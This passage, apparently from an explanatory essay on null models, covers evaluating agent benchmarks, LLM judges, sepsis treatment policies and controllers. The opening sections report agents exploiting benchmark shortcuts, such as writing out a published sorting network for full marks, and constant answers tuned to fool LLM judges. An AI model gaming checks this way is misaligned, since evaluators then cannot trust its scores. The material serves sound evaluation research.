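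An empty submission can even get full marks. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run on WildClawBench, another agent benchmark, in which the agent was asked to summarize a book chapter. It read the chapter and stopped without writing a summary. The run received a perfect score even though the benchmark's own check had marked the submission as invalid. The run came from a set that the researchers had selected as suspicious, so it can't be used to estimate how often such errors occur.

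### Exposed shortcuts and used shortcuts in AutoLab

AutoLab is a set of 36 long research and engineering tasks for agents. Shao, Chen and colleagues examined each task for exposures, which are flaws that let an agent earn credit without the ability the task is meant to measure. They found exposures in 24 of the 36 tasks.

| Source of the exposure | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation pipeline | 11 | Every timed trial uses the same input |
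| Hidden state | 8 | The agent can read the test answers |
| Public answer | 4 | The best solution is already published |
| Predictable task generator | 1 | The task reveals the structure of the reference solution |
| None found | 12 | – |

Hidden state and the evaluation pipeline together account for 19 of the 24 exposed tasks. A constant answer could probably pass some of these tasks. One task is to write a fast program that joins two tables of data, but the agent can read the expected number of matches and a checksum. A program that returned those two numbers would finish almost instantly without joining anything.

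An exposed task doesn't mean that an agent exploited it. The study gives no total for how many agents used a shortcut on AutoLab, but it describes four cases in detail:

- *Sorting network.* The task was to find a network that sorts 16 inputs with as few comparisons as possible. The agent wrote out a published network with 60 comparisons and received full marks. This agent did use the shortcut.
- *Small game-playing network.* The correct labels for the test positions were in the agent's workspace. A program with no trained parameters could have returned them and earned the highest reward. The records don't establish whether the agent did so.
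- *Table join.* The agent wrote a genuine program and didn't use the stored numbers.
- *Sorting 50 million integers.* The same array appeared in all five timed trials, so a program could have saved the first result and reused it. The agent wrote a genuine sorting program.

The abstract reports "exposures and reward hacking" in 66.7% of AutoLab tasks, but that percentage counts all 24 tasks with an exposed shortcut, whether or not an agent used it. Only one of the four cases described in detail is a confirmed use. Similarly, a tuned constant's score on AlpacaEval shows that the benchmark can be exploited, but not that ordinary entrants exploited it. A benchmark developer should repair all 24 tasks, since a later agent may take a shortcut that an earlier one ignored, but can keep the scores of agents that solved the tasks properly.

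Shao, Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.5 as the audit's judge to examine the records of each run. They checked its verdicts against human labels on 53 runs from a different benchmark, Frontier Science. It flagged 31 runs for copying a source, 29 of them correctly, and missed 9 of the 38 runs that had copied. This check doesn't measure its accuracy on AutoLab.

### Do filters repair the measure?

The simplest response to the AlpacaEval result is to reject known constant answers, or any entrant that gives the same answer to every question. This would block the 2024 submission but wouldn't fix the weakness it exploited. The submission used a constant answer only to make the demonstration clear. An entrant could exploit the same weakness by attaching the same kind of text to ordinary answers, or by using a language model to vary the text for each question.

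Zheng and colleagues tested two broader defenses. The first keeps the judge's real prompt secret and publishes only paraphrases. Using the smaller Llama judge, they tuned a constant answer on four paraphrased prompts and tested it on the original prompt. It still had a length-controlled win rate of 92.1%, compared with 95.4% for a constant answer tuned on the original.

The second defense is a perplexity filter, which rejects text to which a small language model assigns too low a probability. The researchers set the threshold at the highest perplexity among GPT-4 Preview's answers, so that the filter would accept all of them. The constant answer with the 76.8% win rate also passed. A stricter threshold might catch it but would also reject some genuine answers.

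Since 2024, researchers have also tried to improve the judge itself. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* introduces judges with false positive rates near 0% on all ten of the short constant answers it tests. This is an improvement, especially for training, where a policy can stumble on such an answer. But it doesn't show that the new judges would withstand a deliberate search for an answer that fools them. With the larger Llama judge, the constant answer scored only 0.4% before the answer was tuned and 95.1% afterwards.

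A judge must also recognize good answers. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) recommends separate evidence on whether a judge's output is valid, how it treats clones, and whether it is useful for the intended task. Its study of 102 rows passed every clone test but failed both strict tests of usefulness. A judge with no preferences can easily pass a null test, so a developer who selects judges only for their resistance to constant answers could end up with a useless one.

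Rankings based on human votes can also be manipulated, though a trick with the prompt's layout wouldn't fool the voters. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking people to choose between two anonymous answers. Using an offline simulation of the site, *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* estimates that an attacker could change the ranking with about a thousand votes if the site had no protection against bots.

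When a task has a correct result, the better repair is to check it directly. Zhang and colleagues classified the main scorers of nine agent benchmarks and found that six check an outcome, such as the final state of a database or whether a program passes its tests. An agent then gets no credit for convincingly describing work it didn't do. The tests still need protection, as AutoLab's readable answers show. A cover letter has no correct result to check, so the evaluator has to keep using a judge and repeat the tuning attack after each repair to see whether the attainable score has fallen.

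## What if the policy is scored from past records?

In all the cases so far, an evaluator could run the null model, but doctors can't withhold treatment from critically ill patients to find out how a do-nothing policy would score. Simulators avoid this problem but can have lenient scoring. When the score ignored tumour growth during treatment breaks, the learned policy in the cancer simulator of *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (2026) tied with a rule that withheld treatment whenever it could.

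Medical researchers often rely on off-policy evaluation, which uses records produced by one policy to estimate how another would perform. In hospital records, the policy that produced the data is whatever the clinicians did. A null policy of never treating anyone is easy to include because scoring it takes only a calculation, but that calculation can give it a better score than the clinicians.

### Importance sampling

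Many methods of off-policy evaluation build on importance sampling, which gives each past patient a weight so that the records resemble those the new policy would have produced. The weight of patient n is

wₙ = Π π_e(aₜ | sₜ) / π_b(aₜ | sₜ)

The product runs over all the treatment decisions in the patient's record. At decision t, sₜ is the patient's recorded condition and aₜ is the treatment the patient received. π_e is the probability that the new policy would choose that treatment, and π_b is the probability that the clinicians would. If Rₙ is the patient's outcome, there are two common estimates of the new policy's value:

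ordinary: (1/N) Σ wₙRₙ

weighted: Σ wₙRₙ / Σ wₙ

Suppose clinicians give a drug to 20% of patients in a certain condition, and the new policy would give it to all of them. Each patient who got the drug has a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 and so stands in for five patients, while those who didn't get it have a weight of 0.

The ordinary estimate is correct on average if the clinicians' probabilities are right and the clinicians sometimes chose every treatment the new policy recommends. But it can vary greatly because a few patients may have very large weights. The weighted estimate is steadier but biased in small samples.

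Many learned policies are deterministic, meaning they recommend exactly one treatment for each condition. π_e is then 1 if the patient received that treatment and 0 otherwise, so a single disagreement makes the product zero. The score therefore depends only on patients who received the recommended treatment at every decision. If clinicians agree with the policy 70% of the time, about 1% of patients with 13 decisions will match it at every decision (0.7¹³).

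### A policy of never treating

Suppose a hospital has 100 patients. Thirty have mild cases, which the doctors never treat, and 5% of them die. Seventy have severe cases, which the doctors always treat, and 30% of them die. Actual mortality is 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 30% = 22.5%.

A policy of never treating matches only the 30 mild cases, so its estimated mortality is 5%. It seems to save more than three quarters of the patients who died. A policy of always treating matches only the severe cases and has an estimated mortality of 30%, so treatment appears to cause deaths.

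Recording how ill each patient was doesn't help here, because every severe patient was treated, so the records contain no outcomes for untreated severe patients. If 60% of severe patients would die without treatment, the true mortality of the never-treat policy is 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 60% = 43.5%.

Now suppose the doctors left 7 of the 70 severe patients untreated for reasons unrelated to their chances of survival, and 60% of those 7 died. Importance sampling can then give the correct answer, but only if the records include severity.

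| Records | Actual mortality | Estimated mortality if nobody is treated |
|---|---|---|
| All severe patients treated | 22.5% | 5% |
| 7 severe patients untreated, severity not recorded | 24.6% | 15.4% |
| 7 severe patients untreated, severity recorded | 24.6% | 43.5% |

In the second row, all 37 untreated patients have the same weight, so the mild cases dominate the estimate. Severity is a confounder, a factor that affects both the treatment and the outcome, and leaving it out makes a dangerous policy look better than the doctors. In the third row, each of the 7 untreated severe patients has a weight of 10. The estimate is right on average, but one more or one fewer death among them would change it by 10 percentage points.

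### The AI Clinician and four policies for sepsis

Doctors treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but they disagree about the best doses. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, trained a policy on intensive-care records to choose the doses. Their system, the AI Clinician, sorts patients into 750 states and picks one of 25 dose combinations every four hours, aiming to keep the patient alive for 90 days.

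The paper used past records to estimate that the AI Clinician's treatments had a reliably higher value than the clinicians' own. It also reported that, in the records of a separate group of patients, mortality was lowest among those whose actual doses matched the system's recommendations.

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, examined how far such estimates can be trusted. Komorowski and two other members of the AI Clinician team were among the authors. The researchers used records of 19,275 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care stays. They randomly split the data 50 times, each time learning a policy from 80% of the patients and scoring it on the other 20%. They also scored the physicians' policy, one that chose doses uniformly at random, and one that never gave either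 treatment.

One of their estimators, a doubly robust one, predicted outcomes with a fitted model, then used importance weights to correct the model's errors. Most of the learned policy's scores from this estimator were above the physicians' average, while the scores of the random and no-treatment policies often fell well below it. But the median scores of all four policies were close.

The fitted model also overestimated the learned policy's value. Survival earned +100 and death −100, with later rewards discounted. On this scale, the physicians' 21% mortality corresponds to a value of about 30, and zero mortality with stays of the usual length would correspond to about 51. The estimate for the learned policy from the model alone was about 70. Gottesman and colleagues warn that some of this overestimation carries over to the doubly robust estimate.

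They repeated the comparison with a weighted estimator that uses no outcome model. The learned policy's apparent advantage disappeared, and never treating anyone seemed the best of the four policies. As in the 100-patient example, the patients who matched the no-treatment policy were less ill to begin with.

The learned policy's score rested on few patients too. The next table counts the patients in the test data who had a non-zero weight.

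| Policy | Patients counted | Average length of their records |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' own | 3,855 | 13 intervals (52 hours) |
| Always the physicians' most common choice | 167 | 6 intervals (24 hours) |
| Learned | 25 | 3.7 intervals (15 hours) |

Even a deterministic policy designed to match the physicians' as closely as possible keeps only 4% of the patients, and the learned policy keeps 0.6%. Those patients also had unusually short stays, so they were not representative.

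Gottesman and colleagues used the same null policies to test the other kind of evidence, that patients do best when their doses match the policy's recommendations. They plotted mortality against the difference between the recommended and actual doses. The learned policy produced a U-shaped curve, with the lowest mortality where the doses agreed. The random and no-treatment policies also produced U-shaped curves, and for vasopressors the three curves were indistinguishable.

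For the no-treatment policy, the difference is the dose the patient received, and sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often. The other curves look similar because the researchers grouped the doses into categories that are mostly tiny compared with the largest doses, so recommending one of them is almost the same as recommending nothing. The AI Clinician's result may have had a different cause, but agreement between doses and survival is weak evidence if a policy of never treating anyone can produce it.

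### The zero-drug policy and the authors' reply

In 2019, Jeter and colleagues criticized the AI Clinician after building their own version of it. They found that a zero-drug policy outscored the clinicians in most of their runs. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied with several arguments:

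- The estimate for the zero-drug policy discards any data in which a patient received a drug, so it covers only the healthiest patients. The policies of the clinicians and the AI, by contrast, operated on all patients.
- The AI's recommendations are very different from no treatment. On average it gives higher doses of vasopressors than clinicians do, and it is more sparing with fluids. If a bias towards healthy, untreated patients had been important, the AI would mostly have recommended neither.
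- The clinicians' policy is closer to the zero-drug policy than the AI's is, yet it has the lowest score of the three.
- The AI chooses among treatments that clinicians use fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the decisions in the training data matched its recommendation.
- Jeter and colleagues used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both fluids and vasopressors. Their results therefore don't show whether the original findings are reproducible. Their selection of patients also leaves out the difficult decision of whether to start a drug at all.

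Komorowski and colleagues also acknowledged that off-policy evaluation is very difficult and that their estimator may be biased. They described the AI Clinician as a proof of concept, not a medical device, and said it needed prospective testing, in which researchers follow new patients, before any clinical use.

### Does the reply clear the learned policy?

The reply gives a convincing general explanation of why a zero-drug policy scores well, but it doesn't quite fit the patients Jeter and colleagues used. If all of them received both treatments during the period under study, a strict zero-drug policy would match no complete record and so have no score. The estimate presumably came from parts of records, or from a version of the policy that gave other treatments a small probability. Either way, patients who received few drugs would probably have counted most, so the bias would be similar.

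The explanation applies to the AI's score as much as to the zero-drug policy's, so it doesn't show that the AI's score is reliable. Importance sampling discards patients for any deterministic policy that departs from what the clinicians did. Komorowski and colleagues explain later in the reply that only the segments of treatment where the evaluated policy agrees with the clinicians' count towards the estimate. In Gottesman and colleagues' similar experiment, this left 25 of 3,855 patients.

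The AI's preference for vasopressors is good evidence that it didn't simply learn to withhold treatment. But its score depends on the patients who happened to get its combination of more vasopressor and less fluid, and they may have been healthier or sicker than average in ways that the records don't capture. We can't tell from the doses whether any such difference raised or lowered the AI's score.

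The clinicians' low score doesn't strengthen the case for the AI either. The estimate for the clinicians' policy includes every patient, even the sickest. If the estimates for the other two policies left out the sickest patients, the clinicians would score lowest, as they did in Jeter and colleagues' results.

The 5% figure applies to single decisions. If clinicians agree with a recommendation 5% of the time, three decisions in a row will all match in only 1 of 8,000 cases. Clinicians agreed with the AI more than 5% of the time in most states, but agreement has to be very high for many complete records to match.

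Restricting a policy to common treatments addresses a different risk, which arises during learning. The policies that Gottesman and colleagues trained tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. The records contained many such patients who had died despite aggressive treatment and almost none who had gone untreated, so the algorithm favoured the option with few recorded deaths. The restriction makes this mistake less likely, but it doesn't remove confounding among the common treatments.

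The reply also reports a check on the AI Clinician's model of how patients' conditions change. In 2.5 million simulated cases that followed the clinicians' policy, mortality was 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the real data. The model is therefore accurate for the treatments that clinicians usually chose, but this check doesn't test whether it is accurate for a policy that chooses differently.

Confounding can also make withholding treatment look more dangerous than it is. Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control*, point out that families sometimes decide, after talking to the doctors, to stop extraordinary measures, and that their data didn't include these decisions. Deaths that follow such a decision then count against withholding treatment. Nanayakkara and colleagues considered off-policy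 estimates so unreliable for sepsis that they put theirs in the supplement and didn't claim that their policy would save more patients than clinicians do.

The zero-drug policy's high score is therefore evidence against the estimator, not directly against the AI Clinician. Subtracting the null model's score gave the gain to be explained for the other null policies, but it doesn't work here because the two scores come from different groups of patients. A more useful check would compare how ill the patients behind the AI's score were on admission with how ill the rest were. A large difference would be a clear warning, though a small one wouldn't rule out unrecorded differences.

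### Why random treatment can win

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, looked for the same problem on a larger scale. They ran 17,550 evaluations on MIMIC-III sepsis data, combining ten policies with different estimators, rewards and patient groups. Their null policies included choosing doses at random, never giving either drug and always giving the maximum dose. In some evaluations, random treatment scored higher than the reinforcement-learning policies.

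A random policy gives each of the 25 dose combinations a probability of 1/25, so a patient's weight depends only on how unusual the treatment was. A decision that clinicians make half the time multiplies the weight by 0.04/0.5 = 0.08, while one they make 1% of the time multiplies it by 4, which is 50 times as much. After five decisions, a patient with five rare treatments has about 300 million times the weight of a patient with five common ones. The random policy's score can then depend almost entirely on whether one patient whose treatment was unusual survived, so a high score doesn't mean that random doses are good for patients.

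Luo and colleagues argue that researchers should include naive policies because a naive policy that outscores clinicians may reveal a flaw in the evaluation. They also recommend comparing learned policies with a network trained only to copy clinicians. This network is a null model for the use of outcomes because it is trained on the same records, but without data on which patients survived.

### Null policies in the sepsis studies of 2026

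*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) includes both a random policy and policies that copy clinicians. Its system, R-LLMC, uses a language model trained to imitate clinicians, which proposes eight doses at each decision. A separate network sets aside proposals on which its two value estimates disagree too much, then picks the one with the highest estimated value. The researchers tested the system on 500 MIMIC-III patients, with outcomes on a scale from −1 to 1.

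| Policy | Doubly robust estimate (95% interval) | Outcome model alone | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −1.498 (−1.996 to 0.838) | 0.395 | 1.0 |
| Clinicians | 0.667 (0.644 to 0.691) | 0.567 | 500 |
| Network that copies clinicians | −0.481 (−0.819 to 0.896) | 0.583 | 2.5 |
| R-LLMC | 0.881 (0.762 to 0.968) | 0.685 | 1.9 |

The effective sample size is 1/Σuₙ², where uₙ is patient n's share of the total weight. It is 500 if all 500 patients have equal weight and 1 if a single patient has all the weight.

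R-LLMC appears to beat the clinicians by 0.214 (95% interval 0.091 to 0.300). But the random policy's score of −1.498 is impossible, because even a policy that killed every patient couldn't score below −1. The copying network should score about the same as the clinicians, yet its estimate is more than a point lower. The estimator therefore fails on two policies whose scores we can roughly predict, and R-LLMC's effective sample size is as small as theirs. One patient accounts for about two thirds of R-LLMC's total weight.

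The outcome model gives more plausible numbers and also estimates a gain of 0.118 for R-LLMC. However, it values the clinicians at 0.567, which is 0.100 below the doubly robust estimate. That estimate is probably the better one for the clinicians, because it weights every patient equally. If so, the model's error is nearly as large as its estimated gain for R-LLMC. Pei and colleagues disclose the small effective sample sizes and say that their results are not evidence of lower mortality. Their intervals omit the uncertainty from training the models.

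They took a different approach with 571 patients at a hospital in Beijing, mixing every policy with the clinicians' behaviour so that each treatment's probability stayed within a factor of 20 of its probability under the clinicians' policy. This kept the weights under control, but the policies being evaluated were no longer the original ones. The random policy scored 0.330, the same as the clinicians, and R-LLMC's lead of 0.058 was within the margin of error (−0.043 to 0.172). The tie shows that the estimator had little power to distinguish policies after the mixing. It can't show that random treatment is as good as a doctor's, because the policy tested was partly the doctors' own.

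*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses null models at two stages. A language model rated the course of each patient's illness from the discharge summary, and the researchers trained a reward to agree with the ratings. They then shuffled the ratings among patients and trained the reward again, much as other researchers have trained language models on random rewards. The original reward had a correlation of −0.57 with mortality. The reward trained on shuffled ratings had a correlation of 0.03 with mortality and was also only weakly correlated with the other outcomes, so the original reward must have learned something from the ratings.

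The evidence for the resulting treatment policy is less convincing. Tan and colleagues found that patients did worse when their clinicians' doses were further from the policy's recommendations, after adjusting for factors such as age and initial severity. Distance from a random policy had only weak or inconsistent associations with outcomes, but a random policy is an easy null model to beat here. A no-treatment policy would be harder to beat, because sicker patients get more treatment and so their doses are further from zero. The study doesn't list a no-treatment policy among its baselines.

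The omission matters most for treatment burden (the amount of fluid and vasopressor a patient received), where the new policy had its largest advantage over the alternatives. Any policy that recommends low doses will differ most from what clinicians did when they gave high doses, so part of the association is built into the measure. Adjusting for initial severity helps with the survival results, but it can't account for patients who became sicker later.

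The same problem arises in other diseases. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, tested five families of learning algorithm and 14 reward designs on the records of 44,894 stroke patients. The rewards partly reflected how ill the patients were at the start, and this alone more than accounted for the apparent improvement over physicians. After removing that influence, Rhee found no clinically meaningful overall gain.

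### Evidence from new patients

A prospective trial avoids the matching problem because researchers can follow every patient in it. Assigning the treatment policy at random also keeps sicker patients from systematically ending up in one group. In *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Zhao (2026) reviews medical applications of reinforcement learning and finds many policies developed from past records but few prospective evaluations. Zhao recommends moving in stages, from tests at other hospitals to silent deployment, in which the system runs without influencing care, and then to limited use and controlled trials.

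*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) examines whether clinicians accept recommendations from a model based on the AI Clinician. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) examines how AI advice affects their decisions. Such studies can show how a recommendation changes what a doctor does, but a trial is needed to measure whether the change helps patients.

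Doctors may accept, modify or ignore a recommendation, so a trial would test the doctor and the system together. The suitable null model is then ordinary care without the system, not a zero-drug policy.

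## How should a null model be chosen and the comparison run?

Ecologists argued for more than twenty years about how to choose a null model, and many of their mistakes have counterparts in tests of policies. The dispute began with Jared Diamond's 1975 study of birds in the Bismarck Archipelago, near New Guinea. Some pairs of species there form a "checkerboard", in which each species lives on several islands but never on the same island as the other. Diamond explained this and similar patterns by "assembly rules" based on competition. For example, two species that need the same food may not both survive on a small island.

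Connor and Simberloff (1979), in *The Assembly of Species Communities*, objected that chance could also produce the patterns Diamond had attributed to competition. Their null model starts with a table that has a row for each species, a column for each island, and a mark wherever a species lives. It moves the marks at random but keeps the total of every row and column, so each species still lives on the same number of islands and each island still has the same number of species. Many of Diamond's patterns also appeared in these random communities. Connor and Simberloff concluded that the patterns alone couldn't establish any assembly rules.

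Critics replied that the null model already contained the effect of competition, because competition may have determined how many islands each species lives on. Colwell and Winkler (1984), in *A null model for null models in biogeography*, called this the Narcissus effect.

Suppose two species each live on 2 of 12 islands and share none, but each would live on 9 if it had no competitors. Without competition they would have to share at least 6 islands, so competition has reduced the overlap from at least 6 to none. A null model that places each species on 2 islands at random would not detect this effect, because the species would share no islands 68% of the time. The model fails because competition has already reduced the number of islands per species that it uses as an input.

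Dropping the totals can cause the opposite mistake. If a coin flip decides whether each species lives on each island, two species share no island only 3% of the time. The same records then look like good evidence of competition, even if both birds are rare only because they are poor fliers. Gotelli (2001), in *Research frontiers in null model analysis*, calls this kind of false alarm the Jack Horner effect. An ecologist can't tell from the records which null model is right without knowing why the birds are rare.

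In 2001, Gotelli still considered the role of competition unresolved, although he cited his own survey with a colleague, which found patterns consistent with Diamond's rules in most communities. The Narcissus effect makes competition harder to detect, so a pattern that stands out despite it is more convincing, but failing to find one proves little. Fifteen years later, *The tangled link between β- and γ-diversity* (2016) argued that the effect weakens null-model studies of how the mix of species varies from place to place.

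### Keep everything except the credited ingredient

Gotelli's rule is that a null model may include as much structure as the data and the biology justify, as long as it excludes the mechanism under test. It doesn't have to be random in every respect. Colwell and Winkler, quoted in McClain (2007), describe the comparison as one with "patterns generated by a particular model of the world".

To apply the rule to a policy, a developer can start by writing down the claim, for example that a cooling controller saves energy because it responds to its sensors. The null model should then ignore the sensors but keep the same equipment, safety limits and training days, with a similar amount of tuning. A well-tuned fixed schedule meets this description.

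A null model is too weak to test a claim about one feature of a policy if it also lacks other useful features. A controller that does nothing ignores its sensors, but it also never cools the building, so beating it is little evidence that the sensors help. Ecologists made a similar mistake with the number of species per genus (a group of closely related species). Small communities have fewer species per genus by chance, because if an island has only two species, they will probably come from different genera. Ecologists overlooked this when they saw that islands usually have fewer species per genus than the mainland and took it as a sign that close relatives compete. In 1929, Maillefer estimated the chance effect for plants by drawing species from a shuffled deck of cards. According to Gotelli, later analyses that allowed for it found slightly more species per genus on islands than chance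 would produce, the opposite of what competition predicts.

A null model is too strong if it has an advantage that no real policy could have. Suppose the developer picks the best fixed schedule separately for each test day, after seeing the results. The schedules then contain information about each day's weather, and even an excellent controller might lose to them.

The Narcissus effect can also make a null model too strong. Suppose a developer trains a controller, notices that good controllers have settings within a narrow range, and then draws random controllers from that range. They will probably do well, because the range itself came from training. The developer should therefore fix the range before training begins. A null model that replays the learned controller's recorded actions has a similar problem, because the controller may have needed its sensors during training to find those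 actions.

Sometimes two null models are both reasonable and give different answers. Gotelli's example is that few large-bodied species have large populations. If we expect species to be spread evenly over all combinations of body size and population size, their scarcity looks striking. But suppose 5% of 1,000 species are large-bodied and 5% have large populations. If the two traits are unrelated, we would expect only two or three species to have both. Gotelli thinks such disagreements are useful because researchers then have to say what they would expect without the mechanism being tested. A developer whose null models disagree in this way should report both comparisons.

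Researchers can also test the null model itself. Gotelli recommends running it on artificial data, some purely random and some with a known pattern, to measure how often it gives a false alarm or misses a real pattern. Gotelli and Ulrich (2012) also call for test data with specified amounts of pattern and randomness. For a test of feedback, a developer could use one controller that receives sensor readings but follows a fixed schedule, and another that is known to benefit from its sensors. A good test should find no advantage from feedback for the first and a clear advantage for the second.

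### A cooling controller on 40 test days

Suppose a company has trained a controller for an office building's cooling system. A simulator replays the weather of 40 recorded days that nobody used for training or selection, and every controller runs on all 40. The score combines comfort and energy use on a scale from 0 to 100. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Controller | How the company obtained it | Mean score |
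|---|---|---|
| No action | Leaves the cooling system at its default setting | 61 |
| Random-reward training | Same training as the learned controller, with rewards set by coin flips | 62 |
| Best random controller | Highest scorer on the training days among random controllers, on a matched budget | 69 |
| Best fixed schedule | Highest scorer on the training days among schedules that ignore the sensors | 70 |
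| Learned controller | Training with the real reward | 73 |
| Tuned conventional controller | A standard control rule that an engineer adjusted for this building | 74 |

The first four rows are null models and the last is a strong baseline. The company chose the best random controller and the best schedule using the training days, so luck in that selection doesn't inflate their scores on the test days. The random-reward run began from the same starting controller as the real training, so it also keeps anything that controller had already learned.

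The learned controller beats doing nothing by 12 points. Training on random rewards gains only 1 point over the same baseline, so nearly all of the controller's gain depends on the information in the reward. The best fixed schedule gains 9 points over that baseline, so most of the 12-point gain doesn't require sensors. These results are compatible because the schedule was also chosen for its score. The 1 point and the 9 points come from different comparisons, so we can't add them and treat the remaining 2 as a separate effect.

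The claim about sensors rests on the 3-point lead over the fixed schedule. To measure its uncertainty, the company subtracts the schedule's score from the learned controller's score on each day, which gives 40 differences. Suppose they have a standard deviation of 8. The 95% confidence interval is then

3 ± 2.02 × 8/√40 = 3 ± 2.6

or about 0.4 to 5.6. Here 2.02 is the usual multiplier for 40 observations.

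Pairing the days makes the interval much narrower. Hot days are hard for every controller, so each controller's scores vary from day to day and might have a standard deviation of 15. If the company had tested the two controllers on different sets of 40 days, the interval would have been about −3.7 to 9.7.

The calculation assumes that the 40 differences are independent, which may not be true if the days are consecutive. During a heatwave, the same controller may do better every day. If each day's difference has a correlation of 0.3 with the next day's, and the correlation fades steadily after that, the 40 days contain about as much information as 22 independent ones. The interval then widens to about −0.6 to 6.6, and the evidence that the controller benefits from its sensors is no longer convincing. Choosing test days from different weeks would reduce this problem.

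### The smallest worthwhile gain

With enough data, a test can detect a gain too small to matter. Suppose the company simulates 100,000 independent days and finds a lead of 0.1 points over the fixed schedule, with the same standard deviation of 8. The 95% interval is 0.05 to 0.15, so the lead is almost certainly real. But two different policies almost never have exactly the same average, so a large enough test will nearly always find a difference, whether or not it matters.

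The company should therefore decide on the smallest worthwhile gain before the test. If the sensors and their maintenance cost as much as a 2-point gain would save, a smaller gain over the fixed schedule isn't worth paying for. For simplicity, the next table assumes that in every comparison the smallest worthwhile gain is 2 points and the paired differences have a standard deviation of 8.

| Learned controller compared with | Mean gain | 95% interval | Is there a gain? | Is it at least 2 points? |
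|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 12 | 9.4 to 14.6 | Yes | Yes |
| Random-reward training | 11 | 8.4 to 13.6 | Yes | Yes |
| Best random controller | 4 | 1.4 to 6.6 | Yes | Uncertain |
| Best fixed schedule | 3 | 0.4 to 5.6 | Yes | Uncertain |
| Tuned conventional controller | −1 | −3.6 to 1.6 | Uncertain | No |

The company can claim that the controller's actions and the information in the reward each produce a worthwhile gain. It can also claim that training found a better controller than random search did, and that the controller beats the best fixed schedule the company could find, but not that either of these gains is worthwhile. It has no case for replacing the conventional controller, because the interval excludes a lead of 2 points or more.

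The conventional controller also helps to check the test. It uses the sensors and beats the fixed schedule by 4 points (1.4 to 6.6 under the same assumption), so feedback does improve performance on the test days. If it had only tied with the schedule, the company could have learned little about whether training had worked from a tie between the learned controller and the schedule.

### When a test has too little data

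A small test can easily miss a worthwhile gain. If the company had tested only 10 days and found the same 3-point lead, the interval would have been −2.7 to 8.7. The company could accurately report that the controller "did not significantly beat" the schedule, but it would be wrong to conclude that the sensors don't help, since the gain could be as large as 8 points.

The power of a test is its probability of detecting a gain of a given size. With 40 days and a true gain of 3 points, the power is about 64%. With a true gain of 2 points, it is only about a third, so the company would usually miss a gain that it considers worthwhile. The number of paired days needed for 80% power is roughly

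n ≈ 7.85 (s/δ)²

where s is the standard deviation of the differences and δ is the true gain. This gives 56 days for a gain of 3 points and 126 days for a gain of 2. Showing that a gain is worthwhile takes far more data than showing that it exists. If the true gain is 3 points, it exceeds the threshold by only 1, so the company would need about 500 days.

Results vary between training runs as well as between test days. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes an algorithm from the individual agents it produces, which differ because of their random starting weights and the experience they happen to collect. It compares running one agent to testing one rat and drawing conclusions about the species. The 40 test days in the example can show that this controller beats the schedule, but they can't show that the company would get an equally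 good controller if it repeated the training.

Patterson and colleagues suggest at least 15 runs of each algorithm, and more if the confidence intervals are wide or overlap. Fifteen is a reasonable minimum, but small effects need more, because a test with 15 paired runs has 80% power only if the gain is at least about 0.8 standard deviations. If a developer adds runs in five equal batches, tests for a difference after each batch, and stops as soon as one appears, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%. It is safer to continue until the confidence interval reaches a width chosen in advance, regardless of the estimated gain.

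### Testing for equivalence

A developer may want to show that two policies perform about equally well, for example to justify replacing a learned controller with a fixed schedule. Failing to find a difference isn't enough, because a small or noisy test will usually miss one even if it exists. In an equivalence test, the developer instead presumes that the policies differ until the data show otherwise.

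The developer first chooses a margin Δ, the largest difference that wouldn't matter, which can be the same as the smallest worthwhile gain. The test then has two parts. One must reject the possibility that the new policy is worse by Δ or more, and the other must reject the possibility that it is better by Δ or more. If d is the mean difference and SE its standard error, the policies pass a 5% test on 40 days when

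(d + Δ)/SE > 1.68 and (Δ − d)/SE > 1.68

This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval to lie entirely between −Δ and Δ.

The learned controller scores 1 point less than the conventional one, with a standard error of 8/√40, or 1.26. If the margin is 2 points, this result is 0.79 standard errors from a 2-point shortfall and 2.37 from a 2-point lead. The data therefore exclude a worthwhile lead for the learned controller but not a worthwhile shortfall, so the company can't claim that the controllers are equally good.

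No result from this test could have supported that claim. With 40 days, the 90% interval extends 2.1 points on each side of the mean, so it can't fit between −2 and 2 even if the controllers get exactly the same average. The company could have calculated before the test that it would need at least 46 days to have any chance of passing, and about 140 for an 80% chance if the controllers are equal.

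If the developer only needs to show that a new policy isn't much worse, the first part is enough. This is a non-inferiority test, and it suits a policy with another advantage, such as lower cost.

### Claiming to beat every null model

Researchers who run many tests usually have to make each one stricter, because the chance of at least one false positive grows with the number of tests. They don't need this correction to claim that the learned controller beats every null model if the controller passes each comparison separately.

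Suppose the claim is false because the learned controller is no better than the best fixed schedule. The company will then make the claim only if the lower end of the interval for that comparison is above 0 by chance, which happens at most 2.5% of the time. Requiring the controller to pass the other three tests can only make a false claim less likely, so the limit stays at 2.5% however many null models the company adds.

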